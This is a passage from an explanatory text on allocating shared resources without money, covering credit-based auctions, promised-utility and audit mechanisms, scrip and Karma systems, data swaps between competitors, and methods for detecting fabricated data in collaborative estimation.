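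*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) raised the guarantee to about 0.59 of the ideal, or 0.88 a week for Ana. Participants bid only in rounds that are among their best, and they choose the amount at random so that rivals cannot reliably narrowly outbid them. No mechanism can guarantee more than about 0.63 of the ideal in every case.

Csóka (2026), in *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction*, uses a different benchmark, the *fair floor*. In each round, the highest bidder wins and pays their bid in credits, which the coordinator then destroys. Csóka proved that a participant who adjusts their bids to their remaining share of the credits can secure an average benefit close to their fair floor, even if all the others conspire against them. For a participant who starts with a share *α* of the credits, the fair floor is the average benefit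 they would get by winning each round with probability *u*^(1/*α* − 1), where *u* is the fraction of rounds that matter less to them. If Ana starts with half of the credits, her fair floor is calculated as if she won a round that matters more than 90 per cent of the others about 90 per cent of the time.

With equal shares, each person's fair floor is what they would get if the others had the same distribution of values and the item always went to whoever valued it most. For Ana that is 1.25 a week, half of the ideal total. Someone with a tenth of the credits who needs the item in one round out of ten, and has no use for it otherwise, can expect to win it in about 65 per cent of the rounds when they need it.

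When participants differ, some welfare may be lost even in the long run. Csóka proved that no other allocation could give everybody more than 1.283 times their equilibrium benefit. The coordinator needs no information about values to achieve this, since participants use their own value distributions only to plan their bids. If values are bounded, the average shortfall from the floor shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*T*.

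### Promising future benefit

The coordinator can also record how much benefit it owes each participant. This *promised utility* is an average per round from now on, and it sums up everything in the past that still matters. In each round the coordinator chooses an allocation rule and a rule for updating the promises. Let *γ* be the weight that participants give to the next round relative to the current one. Three conditions must hold.

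- **Promise-keeping:** the current promise equals (1 − *γ*) times the expected benefit this round, plus *γ* times the expected new promise.
- **Honesty:** for a participant with true value *u*, reporting *u* maximises (1 − *γ*)*uP* + *γW*, where *P* is the chance of winning with a given report and *W* is the expected new promise.
- **Feasibility:** whatever the reports, the coordinator can keep all the new promises at once.

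Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the coordinator promises Ana and Ben 1.25 each. When one claims to be busy and the other claims to be quiet, the first gets the microscope and 0.1 of their promise passes to the other. When the claims match, the promises stay the same and a lottery decides who gets the microscope.

Claiming to be busy raises Ana's chance of winning by one half, as before. After multiplying by 1 − *γ*, this is worth 0.05 to her in a quiet week and 0.15 in a busy one. The claim also lowers her expected new promise by 0.1, which reduces her payoff by 0.09. She therefore gains from claiming to be busy only when she is.

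After one such week, Ana's promise is 1.15 and Ben's is 1.35. The coordinator keeps these promises by letting Ana win 40 per cent of ties instead of half. This doesn't reduce the total value they get, because tied claimants value the microscope equally. Once Ana's promise has fallen to 0.75, she loses every tie, and the coordinator could lower it further only by sometimes giving the microscope to the person who values it less. If *γ* is 0.99, a step of 0.01 is enough to keep both honest, so Ana can make 50 more successful busy claims than Ben before reaching this limit.

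Santiago Balseiro and colleagues studied this approach in 2019 for values with a smooth distribution. With two participants, their mechanism's average loss is proportional to 1 − *γ*, and no mechanism can do better, while credit budgets lose at least an amount proportional to √(1 − *γ*). With *n* ≥ 3 participants, they could prove only that the loss is at most proportional to (1 − *γ*) raised to the power 1/(*n* + 4), which shrinks very slowly as *γ* approaches 1. Blanchard and Jaillet closed this gap for any number of participants and extended the results to other distributions. The table leaves out constants.

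| Participants' values | Average loss with discount factor *γ* | Average loss over *T* rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded distribution | at most √(1 − *γ*) | at most 1/√*T* |
| A finite list of values, in the typical case | √(1 − *γ*) | 1/√*T* |
| Smooth distributions | 1 − *γ* | 1/*T*, up to logarithmic factors |
| Frequent exact ties, as with the microscope | exponentially small in 1/√(1 − *γ*) | 1/*T*, up to logarithmic factors |

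The loss depends on how far apart the participants' values are. When two people value the item almost equally, the coordinator can give it to either of them as a reward with almost no loss, but if their values always differ widely, every reward sends the item to someone who needs it much less.

Blanchard and Jaillet treat this geometrically, plotting every combination of average benefits that a coordinator with full information could deliver and keeping the promises inside a ball within that region. The gap between the ball and the region's edge determines how much welfare is lost, and it must be at least a constant times (1 − *γ*)/(*γr*), where *r* is the ball's radius. If the edge is smooth near the best total, a large ball fits close to it and the gap is proportional to 1 − *γ*. If the edge has a corner there, only a small ball fits, and setting its radius equal to the gap gives a gap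 proportional to √(1 − *γ*).

Unlike credit budgets, promised shares make honesty exactly optimal at every stage if the others are honest. But the coordinator must know every participant's distribution of values and be able to commit to its promises.

### Auditing winners

Past reports may be a poor guide to participants' values if participants had reason to lie. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) therefore assumes that the coordinator knows nothing about the distributions of those values but can pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value. The audit happens after the allocation, when the item can't be taken back, so the coordinator can punish a liar only by excluding them from all future rounds.

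The simplest version audits each winner with a fixed probability *p*. Values lie between 0 and 1, so a participant can gain at most 1 from a lie. Anyone who expects a future benefit of more than 1/*p* will not risk exclusion by lying. With *K* participants and *T* rounds, the total loss in any equilibrium is at most *K*(*K* − 1)/*p*, and the coordinator makes *pT* audits on average.

The mechanism can audit less often in early rounds, when participants have more to lose. If Ana expects an average benefit of *μ* per round and *m* rounds remain, an audit probability of about 1/(*mμ*) is enough to deter her from lying. The expected number of audits over all *T* rounds therefore grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

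The coordinator does not know *μ*, so the full mechanism, *AdaAudit*, estimates it from how often each participant wins. It assumes that at least one participant always values the item at some known amount *c* or more.

1. The highest reporter wins, provided the report is at least *c*.
2. The coordinator audits every win by a participant until it has an estimate of the fraction *q* of rounds they win.
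3. It announces each estimate and asks all participants whether it is badly wrong. If anyone objects, it continues to audit that participant's wins and estimates again.
4. After that, it audits the participant's wins with probability 4(1 + *K*²)/(*mqc*), or always if this exceeds 1.
5. It permanently excludes any winner whose report turns out to be too high, and starts new estimates for the rest.

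Participants have reason to object to estimation errors that matter. If the estimate for Ana is too high, the coordinator will audit her too rarely, and the others will object because she could take items from them by lying. If it is too low, the coordinator will audit her too often, and she will object.

Dai and colleagues proved that AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the total loss is at most *K*², however many rounds there are, and the number of audits is at most proportional to *K*³ log *T*/*c*. The total loss from promised utility grows with √*T* when values come from a finite list. Unlike the result for fixed-rate audits, the AdaAudit result does not rule out worse equilibria.

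Suppose two participants each win half of 10,000 rounds and *c* is 0.5. Once the estimates are in place, AdaAudit audits each winner with probability 80 divided by the number of rounds left, or about 470 audits in total. Fixed-rate audits would need to check half of all winners, or 5,000, to guarantee the same maximum loss of 4. With ten participants who each win a tenth of the rounds, AdaAudit would audit every winner in the last 8,080 rounds, so it reduces the number of audits very little unless the scheme runs much longer.

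Some loss and some audits are unavoidable. Every mechanism has a worst-case loss at least proportional to *K*. If the average number of audits is below a certain constant, the loss can grow at least as fast as √(*T*/log *T*), even with two participants. Both limits hold even if the coordinator knows the distributions.

The same bounds hold even if winners can distort the audit result by up to a fixed amount, because everyone exaggerates by that amount and the ranking stays the same. Dai and colleagues also extend their analysis to audits that are occasionally wrong by chance.

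### When participants supply the resource

So far the coordinator has supplied the resource. When participants own it, they can refuse to take part, and an owner whose reports are rationed sometimes would. In one of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, a seller and a buyer trade many items at prices halfway between their reported values. The seller's values normally range from 0.1 to 0.9. Suppose the two link 500 items and the seller happens to value every one at 0.7 or more. The ration forces her to report low values for many of them, so she would lose by trading.

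The coordinator can show each side all the proposed trades and let it reject them as a whole. If both sides expect to gain on average, rejection becomes very unlikely as the number of items grows, and nearly every worthwhile trade takes place. This removes most of the loss that Myerson and Satterthwaite found in a single sale. Letting people reject items one by one would not work in general, because they could lie about some items and then refuse the bad trades that resulted.

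Owners can also earn their credits. In a *scrip system*, participants pay for a service with tokens and earn tokens by providing it to others. Too many tokens can stop the system from working. Suppose that a person gains 1 from receiving the service and loses 0.5 by providing it, and that a benefit they will receive the nth time they need the service is worth 0.9ⁿ as much to them now. Someone with five tokens would spend a sixth the sixth time they need the service, so it is worth at most 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and they are willing to work for it. A seventh is worth at most 0.48, so someone with six tokens refuses to work. If everyone has six tokens, nobody will provide the service.

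Ian Kash, Eric Friedman and Joseph Halpern showed in 2007 that adding tokens raises total welfare until just before such a collapse. Volunteers who provide the service for free can cause a collapse by reducing the need for tokens, while hoarders help prevent one by taking tokens out of use. Too few tokens also discourage trade. Joan and Richard Sweeney described in 1977 how members of a babysitting cooperative in Washington saved their scarce coupons instead of going out, which left others with no chance to earn any. The cooperative issued more coupons, and eventually too few members wanted to babysit.

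*Karma*, which Midhul Vuppalapati and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies earned credits to computing clusters. Users whose needs vary over time lend the capacity they are not using. They earn a credit for each unit someone borrows, and borrowers spend a credit per unit. Users with the most credits borrow first.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are each entitled to 4 servers and start with 5 credits.

| | Ana needs | Ben needs | Cal needs | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cal gets | Credits afterwards (Ana, Ben, Cal) |
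|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 9, 3, 3 |
| Hour 2 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 6, 3, 6 |

In hour 2, Cal has 3 servers to spare and both Ana and Ben want them. A rule that ignores past allocations would give them 1.5 each, but Karma gives all 3 to Ana because she lent her servers earlier. In tests on production workloads, Karma used the cluster as fully as the standard max-min rule and left much smaller differences in performance between users.

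Karma also avoids the main cause of collapse in scrip systems, which is that participants with plenty of credits stop providing service. Owners lose nothing by lending an idle server, so they have no reason to stop. They would have a reason if they could hide servers and use them for private work.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) uses the same name for a different kind of scheme. In its karma economies, participants bid tokens for a common resource, and each winner pays the lowest winning bid. The coordinator then hands out tokens to keep the average balance constant, much as the food banks' charity does at midnight.

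*Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) proposes credits for exchanging airport slots that airlines already hold. An airline that gives up a slot it cannot use could be rewarded even if it has no other flights that day, because it could spend the credits on a slot on a later day.

The threat of exclusion after an audit deters owners less than participants who own nothing. Suppose a department gets a benefit of 5 a week from a shared cluster and could get 4 from its own machines. It would lose only 1 a week if excluded, so the coordinator would have to audit it about five times as often as a department that gets the same benefit but has no machines. Excluding it would also take its machines away from everyone else.

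## Data and other goods that can be copied

The schemes so far allocate goods that only one person can have, such as a flat or a kidney. The owner of a dataset, a patent or a piece of software can hand over a copy and keep the original. If the owners did not compete, a coordinator could give everybody a copy of everything and nobody would lose. But owners are often rivals. If a drug company shares its trial data, a competitor may use it to get a medicine to market sooner.

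*The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) describes how data exchange between close competitors brings the largest technical gains but may weaken the market position of some of them.

### Swaps between rivals

In *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities*, Yang and Kandasamy (2026) design a way to arrange such exchanges without money. Each participant's benefit is the number of datasets it holds minus, for each rival, the number that rival holds multiplied by a *competition level* between 0 and 1. The coordinator knows these levels and everyone's holdings. In each round it proposes swaps, in which two participants copy a dataset for each other. A swap goes ahead only if both accept, and the coordinator never repeats a rejected proposal. Participants may not pass on datasets they received from others, a restriction that real data-sharing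 agreements often include.

A swap always benefits the two who make it, because each gains a dataset worth 1 and loses less than 1 from the other's gain. Any net loss falls on everyone else. Suppose Ana and Ben compete with each other at a level of 0.2, and each competes with Cal at a level of 0.4.

| | Holds at the start | Benefit at the start | Benefit after Ana and Ben swap |
|---|---|---|---|
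| Ana | Dataset 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ben | Dataset 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cal | Datasets 1 and 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Cal loses 0.8, although he keeps everything he had. If individual rationality meant that nobody may end up worse off than at the start, the coordinator would have to block the swap, and Ana and Ben would arrange it privately. Yang and Kandasamy therefore compare joining with staying out while the others trade. Cal gets 0.4 either way, so joining does him no harm. If payments were allowed, Ana and Ben could each pay him 0.4, which would restore his 1.2 and leave each of them with a gain of 0.4.

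They also require *stability*, which means that when the procedure ends, someone has already rejected every swap that would still benefit both sides.

### What no stable protocol can achieve

Ideally, accepting every proposal would be a dominant strategy, the best choice for each participant whatever the others do. Yang and Kandasamy proved that in some cases no stable protocol achieves this. Suppose Ana and Cal hold dataset 1, and Ben and Dia hold dataset 2. The competition level is 0.1 between Ana and Ben, 0.2 between Ben and Cal, 0.3 between Cal and Dia, and 0.4 between Dia and Ana.

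- Suppose the protocol offers someone a swap with a closer rival before one with a weaker rival. If Cal hears from Dia before Ben, for example, and Ana rejects everything, Cal should turn Dia down and wait for Ben.
- The only stable protocol that avoids this offers the swaps one at a time, from the lowest competition level to the highest. But suppose Ana will accept Ben and reject Dia, while Cal and Dia accept everything. If Ben accepts Ana's swap, Cal and Dia swap too, and all three of his rivals gain a dataset. If he rejects it, he swaps with Cal instead, and Ana then refuses Dia. Ben still gets dataset 1, but only one rival gains.

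Yang and Kandasamy therefore require only that accepting be best for each participant when the others also accept. Even this needs a protocol with more than one round. A single-round protocol would have to propose every possible swap in case someone rejected one, and nobody would accept two swaps that bring them the same dataset.

Their other impossibility result concerns holdings. Owners of apples or fuel withhold some to influence the terms of trade and use what they withhold in private, but the owner of a dataset can gain by hiding it just to take a swap away from a rival. Suppose Ana and Cal each report only dataset 1, and Ben reports dataset 2. A stable protocol has to match Ben with one of them, and he would not accept both. Suppose it chooses Ana, who secretly holds both datasets. If she had reported both, only Ben and Cal could have swapped, and both would have gained. By hiding dataset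 2, she receives a copy of something she already has, and Cal gets nothing. At the competition levels in the table, her benefit is 1.2 instead of 0.8. If the protocol always chooses Cal, he has the same reason to hide dataset 2 when he holds both. No stable protocol can therefore make honest reports of holdings an equilibrium in every case.

The coordinator needs another source of information about holdings. Patent registers name the owners, and published papers often reveal which laboratory has which data.

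### The CLEAR protocol

Yang and Kandasamy's protocol, *CLEAR*, works as follows.

1. The coordinator goes through the pairs of participants in order, starting with the least competitive pair.
2. For each pair, it schedules swaps for as long as each can offer the other a dataset they lack.
3. When one of the two has nothing new to offer, it checks whether an earlier partner could have supplied a different dataset. If so, it revises the earlier swap to make room for another one, without changing how many swaps any earlier pair makes.
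4. It proposes all the scheduled swaps at once. If anyone rejects one, it starts another round without the rejected swaps.

To see why step 3 matters, suppose Ana holds datasets 1 and 3, Ben holds 2 and Cal holds 1. Ana and Ben come first. If the coordinator has them swap datasets 1 and 2, Cal has nothing new for Ben. Ben would do better to reject dataset 1 from Ana, get it from Cal, and hope to get the rarer dataset 3 from Ana later. The coordinator prevents this by having Ana give Ben dataset 3 instead, so that he can also swap with Cal for dataset 1.

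CLEAR is stable, and accepting every swap is best for each participant if the others do the same. Rejecting a swap cannot get a participant more swaps with weak rivals, because CLEAR has already scheduled as many of those as it can. Rejecting also cannot undo swaps between other participants. If everyone accepts, CLEAR ends after one round.

Joining is also at least as good as staying out. In the example with four participants, CLEAR proposes that Ana swap with Ben and Cal with Dia. If Ana stays out, Ben swaps with Cal, and Dia, who is Ana's closest rival, gets nothing. Ana then avoids a loss of 0.4 but misses out on a dataset worth 1. In larger groups her absence can change a long chain of swaps, but everyone in the middle of the chain gets the same datasets from somebody else. Only the changes at the ends of the chain affect her, and they never leave her better off, because competition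 levels are below 1.

### When sharing leaves everyone worse off

A stable protocol can leave every participant worse off. Suppose three laboratories hold one dataset each, and each laboratory's benefit is the number of datasets it holds minus 0.9 times the total number its rivals hold. Any two laboratories gain 0.1 each by swapping datasets, so a stable protocol must end with everyone holding all three. Each laboratory's benefit then falls from −0.8 to −2.4. If payments were allowed, a laboratory could pay the other two not to swap, since their swap lowers its benefit by 1.8 and raises their combined benefit by only 0.2.

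Yang and Kandasamy proved that if everyone's competition levels add up to 1 or more, and nobody starts with every dataset, no extra sharing can help one participant without hurting another. If the levels add up to less than 1, the outcome is Pareto efficient exactly when at least one participant holds every dataset. CLEAR produced such an outcome in every simulated case, with up to a million cases per setting, but Yang and Kandasamy have not proved that it always does.

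The core is a poor guide here. With four laboratories, one dataset each and the same competition level, full sharing gives each −6.8. Three of them could leave, trade only among themselves and get −3.3 each. But they gain only because less data is shared, and each would then be tempted to swap with the fourth. *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* (2025) includes a conjecture that core outcomes are unlikely to exist when one participant's gain harms another.

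If participants do not compete and sharing is free, full sharing is in the core, but some may feel that they give more than they get. *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds the fairness condition that each participant's benefit be proportional to its contribution to the total.

### Giving rivals unequal amounts

A central pool can give participants different amounts of data instead of arranging swaps. Yang and Kandasamy expect owners to hide holdings from such a pool too, if it must also be stable. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) presents a rule that avoids this problem when records are interchangeable and firms differ only in how many they have. The paper does not require every mutually beneficial swap to take place.

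In this model, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by the chance that a visitor buys something. More data raises that chance, and customers favour firms with better predictions. Suppose one firm has 300 customer records and another has 100, the chance of a sale with *n* records is *n*/(*n* + 100), and customers divide between the firms in proportion to these chances.

| | Profit with no sharing | Profit with full sharing | Profit under the equal-gain rule |
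|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with 300 records | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Firm with 100 records | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Total | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Full sharing gives the highest total profit, but the larger firm would refuse it. Under the equal-gain rule, the larger firm receives all 100 of the smaller firm's records, which raises its chance of a sale from 0.75 to 0.80. The coordinator then gives the smaller firm just enough records, about 14, for the same proportional rise. Market shares stay the same, and both profits grow by about 7 per cent. This is levelling down again, because the coordinator withholds 286 records that it could copy at no cost. If payments were allowed, the smaller firm could pay the larger one 0.1 for full sharing, and both would earn more than under this rule.

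Colin-Mourre and colleagues proved that no firm gains by understating how many records it has if each extra record improves predictions by less than the one before. If the larger firm hid 100 records, the two firms would look more alike, and the coordinator would give the smaller firm about 29 records instead of 14.

They tested the rule on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, dividing 20,000 records among two to ten simulated firms that predicted which kind of hotel a customer would book. Profits rose by between 8 and 68 per cent, with the largest gains when prediction was hard and the firms were similar in size. The records did not show perfectly diminishing returns, but a firm that understated its holdings while the others reported honestly gained at most 0.04 per cent.

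The firms in this model already have their data. If they still have to collect it, they may leave the work to others.

### Free-riding on a common pool

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) studies participants who do not compete and all want to estimate the same average. Each one's *penalty* is the squared error of its estimate plus the cost of its measurements. Suppose 25 laboratories take measurements with a variance of 100, and each measurement costs 0.01. A laboratory working alone minimizes its penalty by taking 100 measurements, for an error of 1 and a cost of 1. If every laboratory took 20 measurements and shared them, each would have an error of 0.2 and a cost of 0.2.

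But a laboratory that takes no measurements and uses the other 480 has a penalty of only 0.21. If every laboratory reasons this way, the group takes only 100 measurements in total, because beyond that point another measurement would raise the penalty of the laboratory that takes it.

| Arrangement | Total penalty of the 25 laboratories |
|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 50 |
| Everyone gets all the data, and some free-ride | 26 |
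| The coordinator cross-checks data and adds noise | at most 20 |
| Lowest possible total | 10 |

If laboratories cannot invent data, the coordinator can reach the lowest total by sharing the pool only with those that submit at least 20 measurements, but it has to know what measurements cost to set this quota. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 2026) describes a mechanism in which participants report their costs and the value they place on data, and each pair exchanges records one for one. If three laboratories collect 30, 20 and 10 records, they end up holding 60, 50 and 30. Full sharing would give each of them 60, but under this rule the smallest laboratory receives two records from the others for each one it collects.

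The coordinator uses the reports to find the highest collection levels that everyone is willing to keep to. It starts with the laboratory that would stop collecting soonest even if all the others collected at least as much. It fixes that laboratory's level, then repeats this for the rest. Hakim and colleagues proved that the result is Pareto efficient among all the collection levels possible under one-for-one exchange. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if the coordinator can exclude any laboratory that delivers less than its assigned amount and give no credit for extra data. Without this enforcement, a laboratory can pretend to be reluctant so that others collect more, then collect more than it said it would and exchange the extra data for theirs.

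*Accuracy shaping*, which Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2022, gives each participant a machine-learning model whose quality depends on how much data that participant supplied, according to *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange* (2026). Schemes like this reward quantity, so a participant could submit made-up records, collect the reward and leave them out of its own analysis.

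### Catching invented data

Chen and colleagues' answer is to compare each participant's data with everyone else's. In the example, the coordinator does the following for each laboratory.

1. It picks 20 of the other laboratories' measurements at random and hands them over unchanged.
2. It calculates the difference between the average of those 20 and the average of the laboratory's own submission.
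3. It adds random noise to each of the remaining measurements before handing them over. The variance of the noise is proportional to the square of the difference.
4. It tells the laboratory how much noise it added, so that the laboratory can give the noisy data less weight.

Suppose a laboratory takes only five measurements and submits each four times. An average of five measurements is less accurate than an average of 20, so the expected squared difference rises from 10 to 25, and the noise variance rises in proportion. Generating numbers that resemble the five would not help, because their average would have the same error.

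Honest laboratories also receive noise, since two honest averages differ by chance. Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is still an equilibrium, that no participant does worse than it would alone, and that the total penalty is at most twice the lowest possible. If participants have to use the coordinator's estimate as it is, the total can come arbitrarily close to the minimum. Participants who can make their own estimates could weight the data to reduce the effect of the noise, and so collect less.

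The guarantee weakens when participants' costs differ. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three laboratories, where the total penalty is lowest if the laboratory with the cheapest measurements takes them all. That laboratory's penalty would be about 4.2, compared with 3.6 if it worked alone. The paper therefore compares its mechanism with the lowest total penalty that leaves nobody worse off than working alone. In the worst case, the mechanism's total exceeds this benchmark by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of participants, and no mechanism can avoid growth at that rate. Cross-checking adds a lot to the total when only one participant can collect a certain kind of data cheaply, because others have to collect it too.

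Comparing averages also works less well for other kinds of data. Suppose the records are yes-or-no answers and everyone knows that the true share of yeses is probably near one half. A participant with a small sample can add invented answers, half of them yes, to pull an extreme average towards one half. Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, compare whole distributions instead. The coordinator picks one of the others' records at random and uses the participant's data to predict what fraction of the remaining records lie below it. A larger squared error in this prediction gives the participant a worse score. The coordinator makes the best prediction possible if the data are genuine, so altering the data can only make the prediction worse on average, while adding genuine data improves it. The score determines how much of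 the others' data the coordinator uses to build that participant's model.

The exact version requires the coordinator to know how likely each possible distribution is. A simpler version does not need this information, but it leaves a small possible gain from lying, which shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. For text and images, a neural network converts each item into several hundred numbers, and the coordinator scores each number separately.

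In one test, a participant doubled its 500 genuine sentences with fakes from a small language model, and its average error rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. Doubling 1,000 flower photographs with generated ones raised the error from 0.0002 to 0.0032. Both generators were small, so the tests do not show how easily the method would catch fakes from the best current models. The method also assumes that all genuine data comes from the same distribution, so a hospital with unusual patients could get a poor score for honest records.
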